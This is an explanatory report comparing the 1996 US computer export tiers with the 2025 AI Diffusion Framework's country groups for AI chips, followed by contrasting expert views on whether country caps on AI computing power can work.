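# The 1996 computer export tiers and the 2025 AI diffusion tiers compared

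## What the 1996 and 2025 rules allowed each group of countries to buy

The United States has twice sorted the world's countries into ranked groups to decide how much American computing power each could buy. The first ranking, which took effect in January 1996, had four tiers and covered computers. The second followed in January 2025, had three groups, and covered the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) in 1996, wrote both rules.

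The 1996 tiers were still in force ten years later, with much higher limits and one fewer tier. The 2025 groups were never used, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The 1996 system is still the closest precedent for the 2025 one, but the two rules limited different things and treated buyers who reached the limit differently.

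### Licenses, exceptions and the two units

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most American goods don't need one. Whether an item on the government's control list needs a license depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter send a controlled item without applying for a license if the shipment meets the stated conditions. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), an exporter who relies on an exception certifies on the export documents that the shipment qualifies.

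Both rules applied to re-exports as well as exports. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled American item from one foreign country to another, so a dealer in Singapore who sold an American workstation to a customer in Pakistan had to follow American rules too.

Officials review a company's license application under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the application unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it, and under a "policy of denial" they simply refuse it.

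The 1996 rule measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP) converted a machine's specifications into a single MTOPS figure. This figure was a theoretical peak, and McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the number of operations a computer actually performs varies with the task. For a sense of scale, they repeat an anecdote from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS.

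The 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), counted in total processing performance, or TPP. For the formula it referred exporters to the technical notes of the existing chip controls, which define the TPP of a chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do in their data sheets. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers in the calculation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

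Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS was preparing the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length so that the score is the same for 8-bit numbers, on which the chip is twice as fast.

The 2025 rule relied on adding up the TPP of individual chips. A license applicant had to calculate each chip's TPP and report the total for the whole order. Dividing that total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to read.

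### The 1996 rule: a speed limit for each machine

The 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), carried out a reform that President Clinton had announced on October 6, 1995. It put every country into one of four Computer Tiers, and for most of them it set a speed up to which exporters could ship a computer without applying for a license. (The text has an older vocabulary. It says "general license" for what became a license exception two months later, and "validated license" for one that a company has to apply for.)

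Tier 1 took in Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Turkey. Buyers there could have a computer of any speed.

Tier 2, the largest, covered South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, much of Southeast Asia, most of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, and several Central European states, including Poland and Hungary. Exporters could send these countries machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license. They needed a license for anything faster, and BXA's stated policy was to generally approve applications.

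Tier 3 was a list of 49 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Any buyer there could get a computer of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a license. Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, civilian buyers still needed no license, but military buyers and anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons did. BXA gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which an exporter could ship to a civilian user in India without a license. Above 7,000 MTOPS, every buyer needed a license.

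Under its review policy for Tier 3, BXA would generally approve applications for civilian buyers, even above 7,000 MTOPS. It would judge military and weapons-related applications case by case, considering factors such as the buyer's role in weapons programs and the importing government's relations with countries of concern.

Tier 4 consisted of the seven countries that the State Department listed as supporters of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize the rule for this tier as no computers, but the text was slightly looser. BXA would "generally" deny applications, but exporters needed no license to send machines below 6 MTOPS to Syria and Sudan, and there were a few narrow exceptions for Cuba and North Korea, such as one for journalists who brought a computer in temporarily.

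The drafting was not perfect. Laos appears in the published lists of both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

Every limit applied to a single computer, and the license exception did not cap how many computers a buyer could order or a country could accumulate. The closest it came to a cap was a clause that barred exporters from using the exception when they knew the buyer would use the goods to push a computer past the limit. Exporters also had to record the end user's name, the end use, the number of machines and the price for each shipment of computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

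Another clause barred nationals of the seven Tier 4 countries from using a computer exported under the exception, "either physically or computationally". For commercial customers that met certain conditions, it prohibited only letting those nationals program the computer themselves.

BXA based the limits on a forecast. When the government last revised the controls, in 1993, it expected to review them again within 18 to 24 months because computers were improving so fast. The new review found that workstations with several fast microprocessors, better communication links and software for running problems in parallel were changing the market. From this, BXA concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would become widely available in open international markets within two years, so it made that the civilian limit in Tier 3. It set the Tier 2 limit at 10,000 MTOPS because it concluded that computers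 at or above that level had "a significant number of strategic applications".

McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a list of military applications, drawn from two Stanford studies of the 1990s, that shows how the lines fell:

| Military application | Computer speed it called for (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Design of a joint strike aircraft; some submarine detection and radar work | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Modeling the sea floor in shallow water for submarine design | 8,000 to 9,000 |
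| Simulation of nuclear blasts | 10,457 to 21,125 |
| Advanced aircraft design; impact of blasts on underground structures | 20,000 to 22,000 |

Nuclear blast simulation is just above the 10,000 MTOPS line, which fits BXA's second conclusion. The first row is more awkward, because a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could get a computer capable of helping to design a strike aircraft without a license. So for machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the rule's only protection in Tier 3 was its distinction between civilian and military users.

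The President had also set goals for the reform. Controls should vary with the risk of each destination, they should be effective without needlessly delaying legitimate sales by the American computer industry, and the government should be able to track sales worldwide to see how foreign militaries were using fast computers. The record-keeping served the last goal, since BXA was giving up the power to refuse many sales but still wanted to know about them.

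### The 2025 rule: a ceiling on each country's total

The diffusion rule required exporters to have a license or an exception to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country, including allies. The requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high enough performance per unit of chip area, and computers containing either kind. Most of the rule's text described ways around the requirement, and a buyer's group determined which ones it could use. BIS did not number the groups, but commentators soon called them Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

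The top group had 18 members besides the United States, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025): Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau described them as places whose governments had taken measures against diversion (the movement of chips to forbidden users) and whose companies would use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its partners. A company located in one of these countries could buy chips without a license or a limit if it and its ultimate parent were also headquartered in the group.

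The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone headquartered or located outside the group without permission, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models. BIS itself needed to see the certificate only when a buyer's cumulative purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

The bottom group was Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela among the group's members. License applications faced a presumption of denial, which also applied to companies located elsewhere if their parent was based in one of these countries, such as a German subsidiary of a Chinese company.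 BIS left the existing strict rules for this group unchanged. Under an older exception, exporters could still send certain chips not designed or marketed for data centers after notifying BIS.

All other countries, including India and Iceland, were in the middle group. BIS gave each of them an allocation, which capped the total TPP that licensed exports could bring in. The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, regardless of the country's size. Perkins Coie equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to license applications until a country had used up its allocation, and after that its policy was to deny them.

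A government in the middle group could raise its allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the original amount, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. BIS planned to publish a list of the countries that had done so. The list was empty when BIS last updated it, on January 24, 2025.

Each license application had to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract, so that nobody could reserve part of an allocation speculatively. A license generally lasted one year. BIS would publish on its website a running total of the TPP it had licensed to each country. Chips that broke, got lost or left the country through resale stopped counting toward the allocation, so it limited the stock of chips in a country. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and intended to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

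Buyers could obtain chips outside the country allocation in three ways. The simplest was an exception for small orders. Any buyer outside the bottom group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a license. The limit applied to the buyer, so splitting an order among several suppliers did not raise it. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that the purchase kept it under the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days. These small orders did not count toward a country's allocation because BIS counted only licensed chips.

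The other two routes were for validated end users, data center operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. These operators could receive chips without a license for each shipment. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the requirements covered ownership, supply chains, personnel and cybersecurity, including a strict federal standard for cloud services. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated end user status.

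A universal validated end user had its headquarters in the top group, the United States included. With one authorization it could build data centers anywhere outside the bottom group, subject to limits on where it placed its computing power:

- no more than 25 percent of its total could be outside the top group;
- no more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside the top group;
- if the company was American, no more than 50 percent could be outside the United States.

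Suppose an American cloud company owned chips worth one million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 500,000 of them at home and could place up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000, or 7 percent of its total, in any one country. That is more than the 50,000 or so allocated to a whole country. The 7 percent limit exceeded a country's allocation for any company with more than about 714,000 H100-equivalents in total.

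A national validated end user could have its headquarters anywhere outside the bottom group, and the status applied country by country. Each company had its own allocation in each country where it held the status, starting at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) and rising quarterly to 5.06 billion in 2027. Several companies could hold the status in the same country. BIS stated that chips for either kind of validated end user did not count against the country allocation.

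The 790 million TPP limit applied only to what buyers without validated status could license, so it is misleading to describe the rule as a cap of 50,000 chips per country. A middle-group country could have had several times as much computing power within its borders if it attracted two or three large American operators or if its own companies passed the vetting. To reach that level, it would have needed operators that had accepted American security conditions.

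BIS explained that earlier controls had dealt with countries where even a small number of advanced chips might help a hostile military, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. It reasoned that because training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, limiting where those clusters could be built would also limit where the models could be developed. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import. BIS also wanted foreign companies to have AI for medicine, education and other civilian purposes, and American developers to be able to build abroad. It described the country allocation as enough for local users to develop models short of the frontier. It said the allocations for national validated end users represented clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what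 it expected the most advanced models to need.

In 1996, BXA set the civilian limit for Tier 3 at the level of computer performance it expected foreign buyers to be able to get soon anyway. In 2025, BIS instead estimated how much computing power the leading AI developers would need and set its limits below that.

The diffusion rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numerical values a model acquires in training. The 1996 rules had no close counterpart to this requirement. It applied to models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie put that threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. For countries outside the top group, applications faced a presumption of denial.

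### The two systems side by side

| | 1996 computer rule | 2025 diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Computers and their specially designed components | Advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| What the limit measured | Speed of one machine, in MTOPS | Sum over all licensed chips in a country, in TPP |
| Least restricted | Tier 1: any speed without a license | Top group: any quantity without a license, after a certificate from the buyer |
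| In between | Tier 2: up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license. Tier 3: up to 2,000 MTOPS for any buyer and up to 7,000 for civilians | Middle group: 790 million TPP per country through 2027; up to 1.58 billion with government assurances |
| Most restricted | Tier 4: general denial | Bottom group: presumption of denial |
| Above the limit | Application for a license; general approval for Tier 2 and for civilians in Tier 3 | Policy of denial |
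| Ways around the limit | None needed for most civilian buyers | Small orders up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer; validated end user status |
| What decided the buyer's treatment | Destination, user and use | The same, plus the headquarters of the buyer and its parent |
| Planned life of the numbers | 18 to 24 months | Three years, then annual review |

The two rules differed most in what happened above the limit. Under the 1996 rule, a hospital in Brazil or a bank in India that wanted a faster machine had to wait for a license but could expect to get it. Under the 2025 rule, once a country's allocation was used up, buyers without validated status could get no more chips, however harmless they were. The allocation did not limit the speed of individual chips, though, so a buyer in the middle group could have the newest and fastest model on the market until the country's total ran out,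 whereas the 1996 rule treated the fastest machines as the most sensitive.

The membership of the groups changed a good deal in 29 years. The following table shows nine countries under each rule.

| Country | 1996 tier | Fastest computer for a civilian buyer without a license | 2025 group | Licensed AI chips through 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Tier 2 | 10,000 MTOPS | Top | No limit |
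| Taiwan | Tier 2 | 10,000 MTOPS | Top | No limit |
| Poland | Tier 2 | 10,000 MTOPS | Middle | 790 million TPP |
| Mexico | Tier 1 | No limit | Middle | 790 million TPP |
| Turkey | Tier 1 | No limit | Middle | 790 million TPP |
| Israel | Tier 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | Middle | 790 million TPP |
| India | Tier 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | Middle | 790 million TPP |
| United Arab Emirates | Tier 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | Middle | 790 million TPP |
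| China | Tier 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | Bottom | Presumption of denial |

Sixteen of the 18 countries in the top group of 2025 had been in Tier 1 in 1996, and the other two, South Korea and Taiwan, had been in Tier 2. The 2025 rule put 12 other Tier 1 countries in the middle group: Austria, Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg, Mexico, Portugal, Switzerland, Turkey and four microstates.

All seven countries in Tier 4 in 1996 were in the most restricted group in 2025. That group also included China, Russia, Belarus, Lebanon and Afghanistan from Tier 3, and some Tier 2 countries, such as Cambodia and Zimbabwe, where buyers in 1996 could get a 10,000 MTOPS computer without a license.

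The middle group in the 2025 rule combined countries that the 1996 rules had put in different tiers. Switzerland and India were two tiers apart in 1996, as were Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The diffusion rule gave all four the same allocation and conditions.

### One rule loosened and the other tightened

BXA presented the 1996 rule as a liberalization, and for nearly every country it was. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Commerce Department required a license in 1992 for exports of computers above 195 MTOPS and raised that threshold to 1,500 in 1994. After January 1996, a buyer in Poland could buy a computer more than six times as fast as the 1994 threshold without a license, and a buyer in Mexico could buy any computer on the market. The regulations also dropped the word "supercomputer" and the special restrictions that went with it. A few provisions were stricter than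 before. BXA added Sudan to the countries that needed a license for low-end computers, and exporters now had to keep records.

The 2025 rule extended controls to countries that had been free of them. BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, starting with China. In October 2023 it widened the controls to other countries of concern, including much of the Middle East, and to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. This older regime covered approximately 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the rest of the world, data center operators could order as many chips as they could afford. The diffusion rule placed Poland, Mexico, Switzerland and many others under both a license requirement and a national ceiling. The license requirement also covered Germany and Japan, but with an exception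 wide enough that BIS described "minimal changes" for them.

The 2025 rule would also have loosened controls for some buyers. In countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where exporters already needed a license for data center chips, the small-order exception would have let a university or start-up buy up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without one.

The 1996 rule loosened restrictions on Tier 2 countries, while the 2025 rule tightened them on the middle group, which complicates any comparison of how the two rules fared. Tier 2 countries were still second-class, but their position was better than it had been the year before. The 2025 rule gave middle-group countries a second-class status they had not had before, and their governments and would-be suppliers could measure exactly what they were about to lose.

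### Timeline

- October 6, 1995: President Clinton announced the reform of computer export controls.
- January 22, 1996: The four Computer Tiers took effect. BXA published the rule three days later.
- March 25, 1996: A reorganization of the regulations introduced the term "license exception" for computer exports.
- July 1999 to January 2002: The Clinton and Bush administrations announced a series of increases in the MTOPS limits, and in January 2001 President Clinton merged Tiers 1 and 2.
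- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS extended the restrictions to further countries of concern.
- October 2, 2024: BIS opened validated end user status to data centers.
- January 13, 2025: The diffusion rule took effect, with compliance due from May 15.
- May 13, 2025: Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule, as reported in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.
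- November 19, 2026: A new rule on remote access to AI chips formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

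## Three views of whether country limits on AI chips can work

BIS withdrew the diffusion rule before any exporter had to comply with it, so nobody knows whether a cap on each country's AI chips would have worked. Some critics based their predictions on the computer controls of the 1990s, while supporters based theirs on how companies train AI models and how few companies can make the chips. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Commerce Department took its own position, which was to control the chips without ranking every country.

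### The 1990s show that such limits fail

James Lewis helped to run the system he criticizes. He worked on the 1999 revision of the computer limits as a Commerce Department official. He was also one of the negotiators of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. He sets out his main argument in an undated article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. It comes down to four premises:

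1. A limit on the speed of one chip or computer doesn't limit what a buyer can do, because the buyer can combine several slower ones.
2. Chips improve so steadily that officials have to keep raising any fixed limit to match what foreign suppliers offer.
3. A country that the United States refuses will build its own industry or buy from someone else, and American companies lose the sales.
4. AI chips resemble the earlier chips in these respects.

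He concludes that "the likely outcome of chip controls is a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry".

Buyers in Tier 3 countries could get around the 1996 limits by combining smaller computers. A civilian buyer in India needed a license for a 20,000 MTOPS computer, but could buy four 5,000 MTOPS workstations without one, connect them and split a problem between them. The rule barred such sales only if the exporter knew of the plan, and the buyer could just not mention it. The diffusion rule's country totals were better protected against this, because connecting chips didn't change the total. Lewis's objection would still apply to chips too slow to need a license, because BIS didn't count those.

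The United States repeatedly raised the MTOPS limits from 1999 to 2002, which fits the complaint about constant revision. Apple used the problem in a 1999 advertisement that showed tanks surrounding a "dangerous" Macintosh. Lewis says the United States has hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips and has never managed it.

He also uses examples outside computing to show that refused buyers find substitutes. Until 1997 the United States let China launch American-made satellites, and in return dozens of American experts could inspect Chinese launches and rockets. Washington then blocked exports of satellites and their components to China, including European satellites with American parts. European manufacturers developed their own components and advertised their products as free of American controls. Some of the smaller American suppliers left the business, and China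 kept improving its rockets despite the ban. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built the Bayraktar, which many observers now prefer to the American models. Foreign companies were also displacing American ones in encryption software until the government lifted its restrictions in 1999, after which the American companies won the market back.

Lewis thinks some controls work. He counts those on the design knowledge behind military jet engines as a success. His earlier essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, *The End of Export Controls*, also credits American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chip-making equipment with setting China back years. He treats chips differently because factories make them in the billions, which makes sales hard to restrict, and because older chips can stand in for new ones. He would therefore sell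 China chips but refuse it the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved part of the way toward this in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.

Lewis writes mostly about China, and the diffusion rule barely changed China's position. A critic who uses his argument against the country allocations must also show that India or Brazil would react to a cap as China reacted to a ban.

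The Brookings Institution commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that the roughly 150 countries in the middle group would not accept an artificial scarcity of chips. Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates could all afford to look for computing power elsewhere. They would try to build supply chains that avoid the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and they would form closer technology ties with China. American chip companies pay for each new generation of chips out of worldwide sales, so losing customers would also slow the research that keeps them ahead.

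The commentary also objects that the limits would favor a few countries and companies. A universal validated end user that reached the 7 percent limit in three middle-group countries would use up 21 of the 25 percentage points it could place outside the top group. So each company would concentrate on the three best markets, probably large ones such as India and Brazil, and most of the others would get very little. The few validated companies would work closely with the officials who had approved them and press for rules that kept newcomers out. Scarcity would raise prices, which would benefit those companies. The shortage would also affect users well outside the AI industry, because the same chips are used for other work, such as graphics and the analysis of large data sets.

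Chip and cloud companies, which had money at stake, made some of the same points. Ned Finkle of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called the rule a "regulatory morass", according to TechTarget. ABC News reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that the limits could push countries to buy from China. Microsoft president Brad Smith told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us to provide the AI they want and need".

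Microsoft's interest was mixed, because the rule let a validated American company build data centers in most of the world, and Smith had said in January he was confident Microsoft could comply. Oracle's interest was clearer, because it had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit. One of its executives published three blog posts on the rule in under two months.

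The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, rejected the country caps in *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) but called the wish to keep advanced American technology from the Chinese and Russian militaries "certainly warranted". Four months later, ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) went further and described cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market as "a cure worse than the disease". This is close to Lewis's position, though ITIF bases its argument on what the controls cost American companies, while Lewis relies more on history.

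### AI computing power is different

The case for the diffusion rule can also be set out as premises:

1. Training the most capable AI models takes very large clusters of advanced chips, and each generation needs larger ones.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips, and they depend on technology that the United States and its allies control.
3. Chips sold to other countries can still serve China, because smugglers can move them and Chinese companies can rent them over a network.
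4. Most useful AI work needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model does.

If all four hold, the United States can cap large quantities of chips outside its closest allies and keep frontier model training in places it trusts, without restricting most users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasoning centers on the need for large clusters. It observed that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and were still increasing it several-fold each year. It feared that future models would help untrained people make chemical or biological weapons, and would strengthen cyberattacks, foreign militaries and mass surveillance. It believed that any export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country.

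BIS partly wanted the largest clusters and the most advanced models to spread in stages, so that officials could learn what each generation could do and develop safeguards before it was widely available. By this standard, a delay of a year or so is a success, even if China or anyone else catches up later. Lewis uses a stricter standard. He accepts that controls can make an opponent's programs more expensive and less capable, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage or make up for the damage to its industry. BIS and Lewis could therefore agree on how long a control delayed China and still disagree on whether it worked.

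BIS also thought it could restrict the hardware without depriving people of its benefits. A hospital can use an AI model over the internet without having its own data center, and the diffusion rule put no new restrictions on that kind of access. The bureau was concerned with where the chips and the model weights were physically located.

Two days after the rule took effect, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, discussed the rule on a podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues 2025). Heim divided the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Only computing power comes as a physical product, so it is the one a government can stop at a border. He called this a blunt tool and said it is complicated by the fact that people can use chips located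 in another country.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that, by the figures Egan had seen, it trained on about 2,000 Nvidia chips for $6 million, a tiny sum by American standards. This raised an obvious objection that a cap on chips achieves much less if clever engineering can replace them. Heim answered that algorithms have been getting more efficient all along, and that DeepSeek's gain might fit the existing trend. Efficiency also complements computing power rather than replacing it. Egan expected American developers to invest in similar improvements and apply them on much larger clusters.

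Heim added that models need chips after training too. OpenAI's o1 and o3, then-new reasoning models, got better answers by working on a problem for longer. The top score on one set of puzzles had cost more than $20,000 of computing per puzzle. A country short of chips could therefore train fewer models and make less use of the ones it had.

Egan compared chips to critical minerals. The United States and its partners have complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for those minerals, but they still have not diversified much because hardly anyone will pay for it. She expected governments that talk about independence from American chips to make similarly little progress, because reproducing the supply chain would take so much money and expertise. Heim noted that all the allies that matter to semiconductor production were in the top group. He judged Chinese chips too weak and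 too scarce in January 2025 to replace American ones abroad, though he wanted someone to check again every six or twelve months.

Lewis agrees with Heim and Egan that controls on chip-making equipment have worked, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Heim and Egan in effect class advanced AI chips with that equipment, as something that very few can make and nobody can easily replace, while Lewis classes them with ordinary processors.

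Heim also thought people overestimated how restrictive the caps would be. Most countries had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions of dollars. Most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States or belonged to large American cloud companies, and those companies could build abroad most easily. Heim considered this an advantage of the rule, since he would rather have Microsoft run a data center in the United Arab Emirates than a local company.

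Egan valued the openness of the diffusion rule, which published the conditions for chip licenses where any company could read them. Until then, officials had settled those conditions for the Gulf in private. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, was closely involved in the terms of a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

Both had reservations. Heim found the top group too rigid, because BIS hadn't said what a country must do to join it. Egan worried that telling other governments who would determine the future of AI would damage trust in American technology generally, even if everyone needed the chips. She also doubted that BIS, which was reportedly short of money and struggling with its existing work, could enforce such a large new system.

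Barath Harithas of CSIS supported the rule more conditionally. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, he describes the country caps as an admission that American officials can't watch every data center. By reducing the number of chips in circulation, the rule would leave fewer to leak to China. It would also tie the middle group of countries to American companies. He gives the example of a data center in Malaysia that carries large debts and needs tenants as soon as it opens. If its owner has to wait for four federal departments to approve it as a national validated end user, loan payments fall due while the racks are empty. The owner would do better to lease the building to an American cloud company that already has approval. Once local customers have built their software on that company's systems, moving to Huawei or another supplier becomes expensive.

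Harithas thought that this arrangement would last only under three conditions:

- complying with the American rules costs less than switching to another supplier;
- the alternatives stay too inefficient even for mid-range work;
- China's AI industry develops more slowly than the United States expects.

He was not confident that they would hold. He cited estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than three quarters of AI data center capacity was already in top-group countries, which supported Heim's point that the caps would change little in most places. But he thought this left out how people react to being told that they may not try, even if they were never going to win. He saw a danger that middle-group countries would slowly drift toward pooling their efforts on a modest computing industry of their own and building on free Chinese models.

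To prevent this, he proposed an intermediate group, Tier 2A, for countries that had large AI investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get bigger allocations and faster approvals, and BIS could revise the limits every year. He also wrongly expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and probably expand it.

### Control chips without ranking the world

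The Commerce Department has never published a full argument for its present position, so this account infers it from announcements and rules. The department shares the diffusion rule's aim of keeping advanced American chips from China. It appears to reason that the danger lies in diversion and remote access, which involve particular companies, data centers and transit countries. On this view, restricting everyone else reduces American companies' sales and other countries' goodwill while doing little to stop diversion or remote access. The United States can get security promises from governments that are eager for chips by negotiating with them directly. Licenses should therefore apply where the risk is, and agreements should govern the largest projects, without a list that grades every country.

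When the department dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation". It also objected to reducing dozens of countries to second-tier status. ABC News reports that the European Commission made the same complaint. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a replacement that would share AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries.

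That week, WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the aim of the old rule had survived. BIS issued three guidance documents on the day it dropped the rule. They covered the use of American AI technology to train and run Chinese models, diverters' tactics, and the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. Kessler and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, were also calling for much higher penalties for exporters who broke the rules.

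In early 2026 the department drafted, then withdrew, a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, just as the diffusion rule had. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft graded purchases by size, not by country. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about 3,800 H100-equivalents by Harithas's conversion, would get quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would need clearance before they applied and would have to let American officials inspect their sites. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more in one country, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents, would probably need its government to give security assurances, and would have to invest in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly accepted a version of this, matching each dollar they spent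 on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in March. While the rule was under review, the department had said it would not return to the diffusion framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*.

The November 2026 rule is the clearest statement of the position so far, although the department's own bureau did not write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The main provision concerns who uses a data center. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows that the operator will provide more than 12 million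 TPP of computing power (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies headquartered in China or elsewhere in the bottom group. Morrison Foerster adds that sites linked to work as one count together toward the limit, so an operator can't stay under it by splitting a customer's computing among them.

This limit applies to a kind of customer, and Malaysia as a country has no quota, but the rule does single out countries. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule describes these countries as places with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's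 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries. The rule also restores the pre-2025 license requirements for countries of concern. The government therefore still keeps lists of countries it distrusts, but it has given up the worldwide license requirement and the cap on each country's total.

Some analysts wanted to combine country tiers with bargaining. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the new administration would face the same security pressures and commercial incentives that had produced the diffusion rule. In May, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) recommended keeping a revised set of country tiers, cracking down on smuggling and using chip access as leverage in deals with individual governments.

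### Who appeals to the 1990s

Lewis does so directly, naming the MTOPS limits. In the CSIS essay, he predicts that keeping AI chips from China will work no better than the earlier effort to stop China from building high-performance computers.

William Reinsch was under secretary of commerce for export administration while the computer tiers were in force, and he testified in that role before the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation and Federal Services (1997). In a 2026 CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists high-performance computers among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. The column is about export controls on the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models, not the 2025 country groups.

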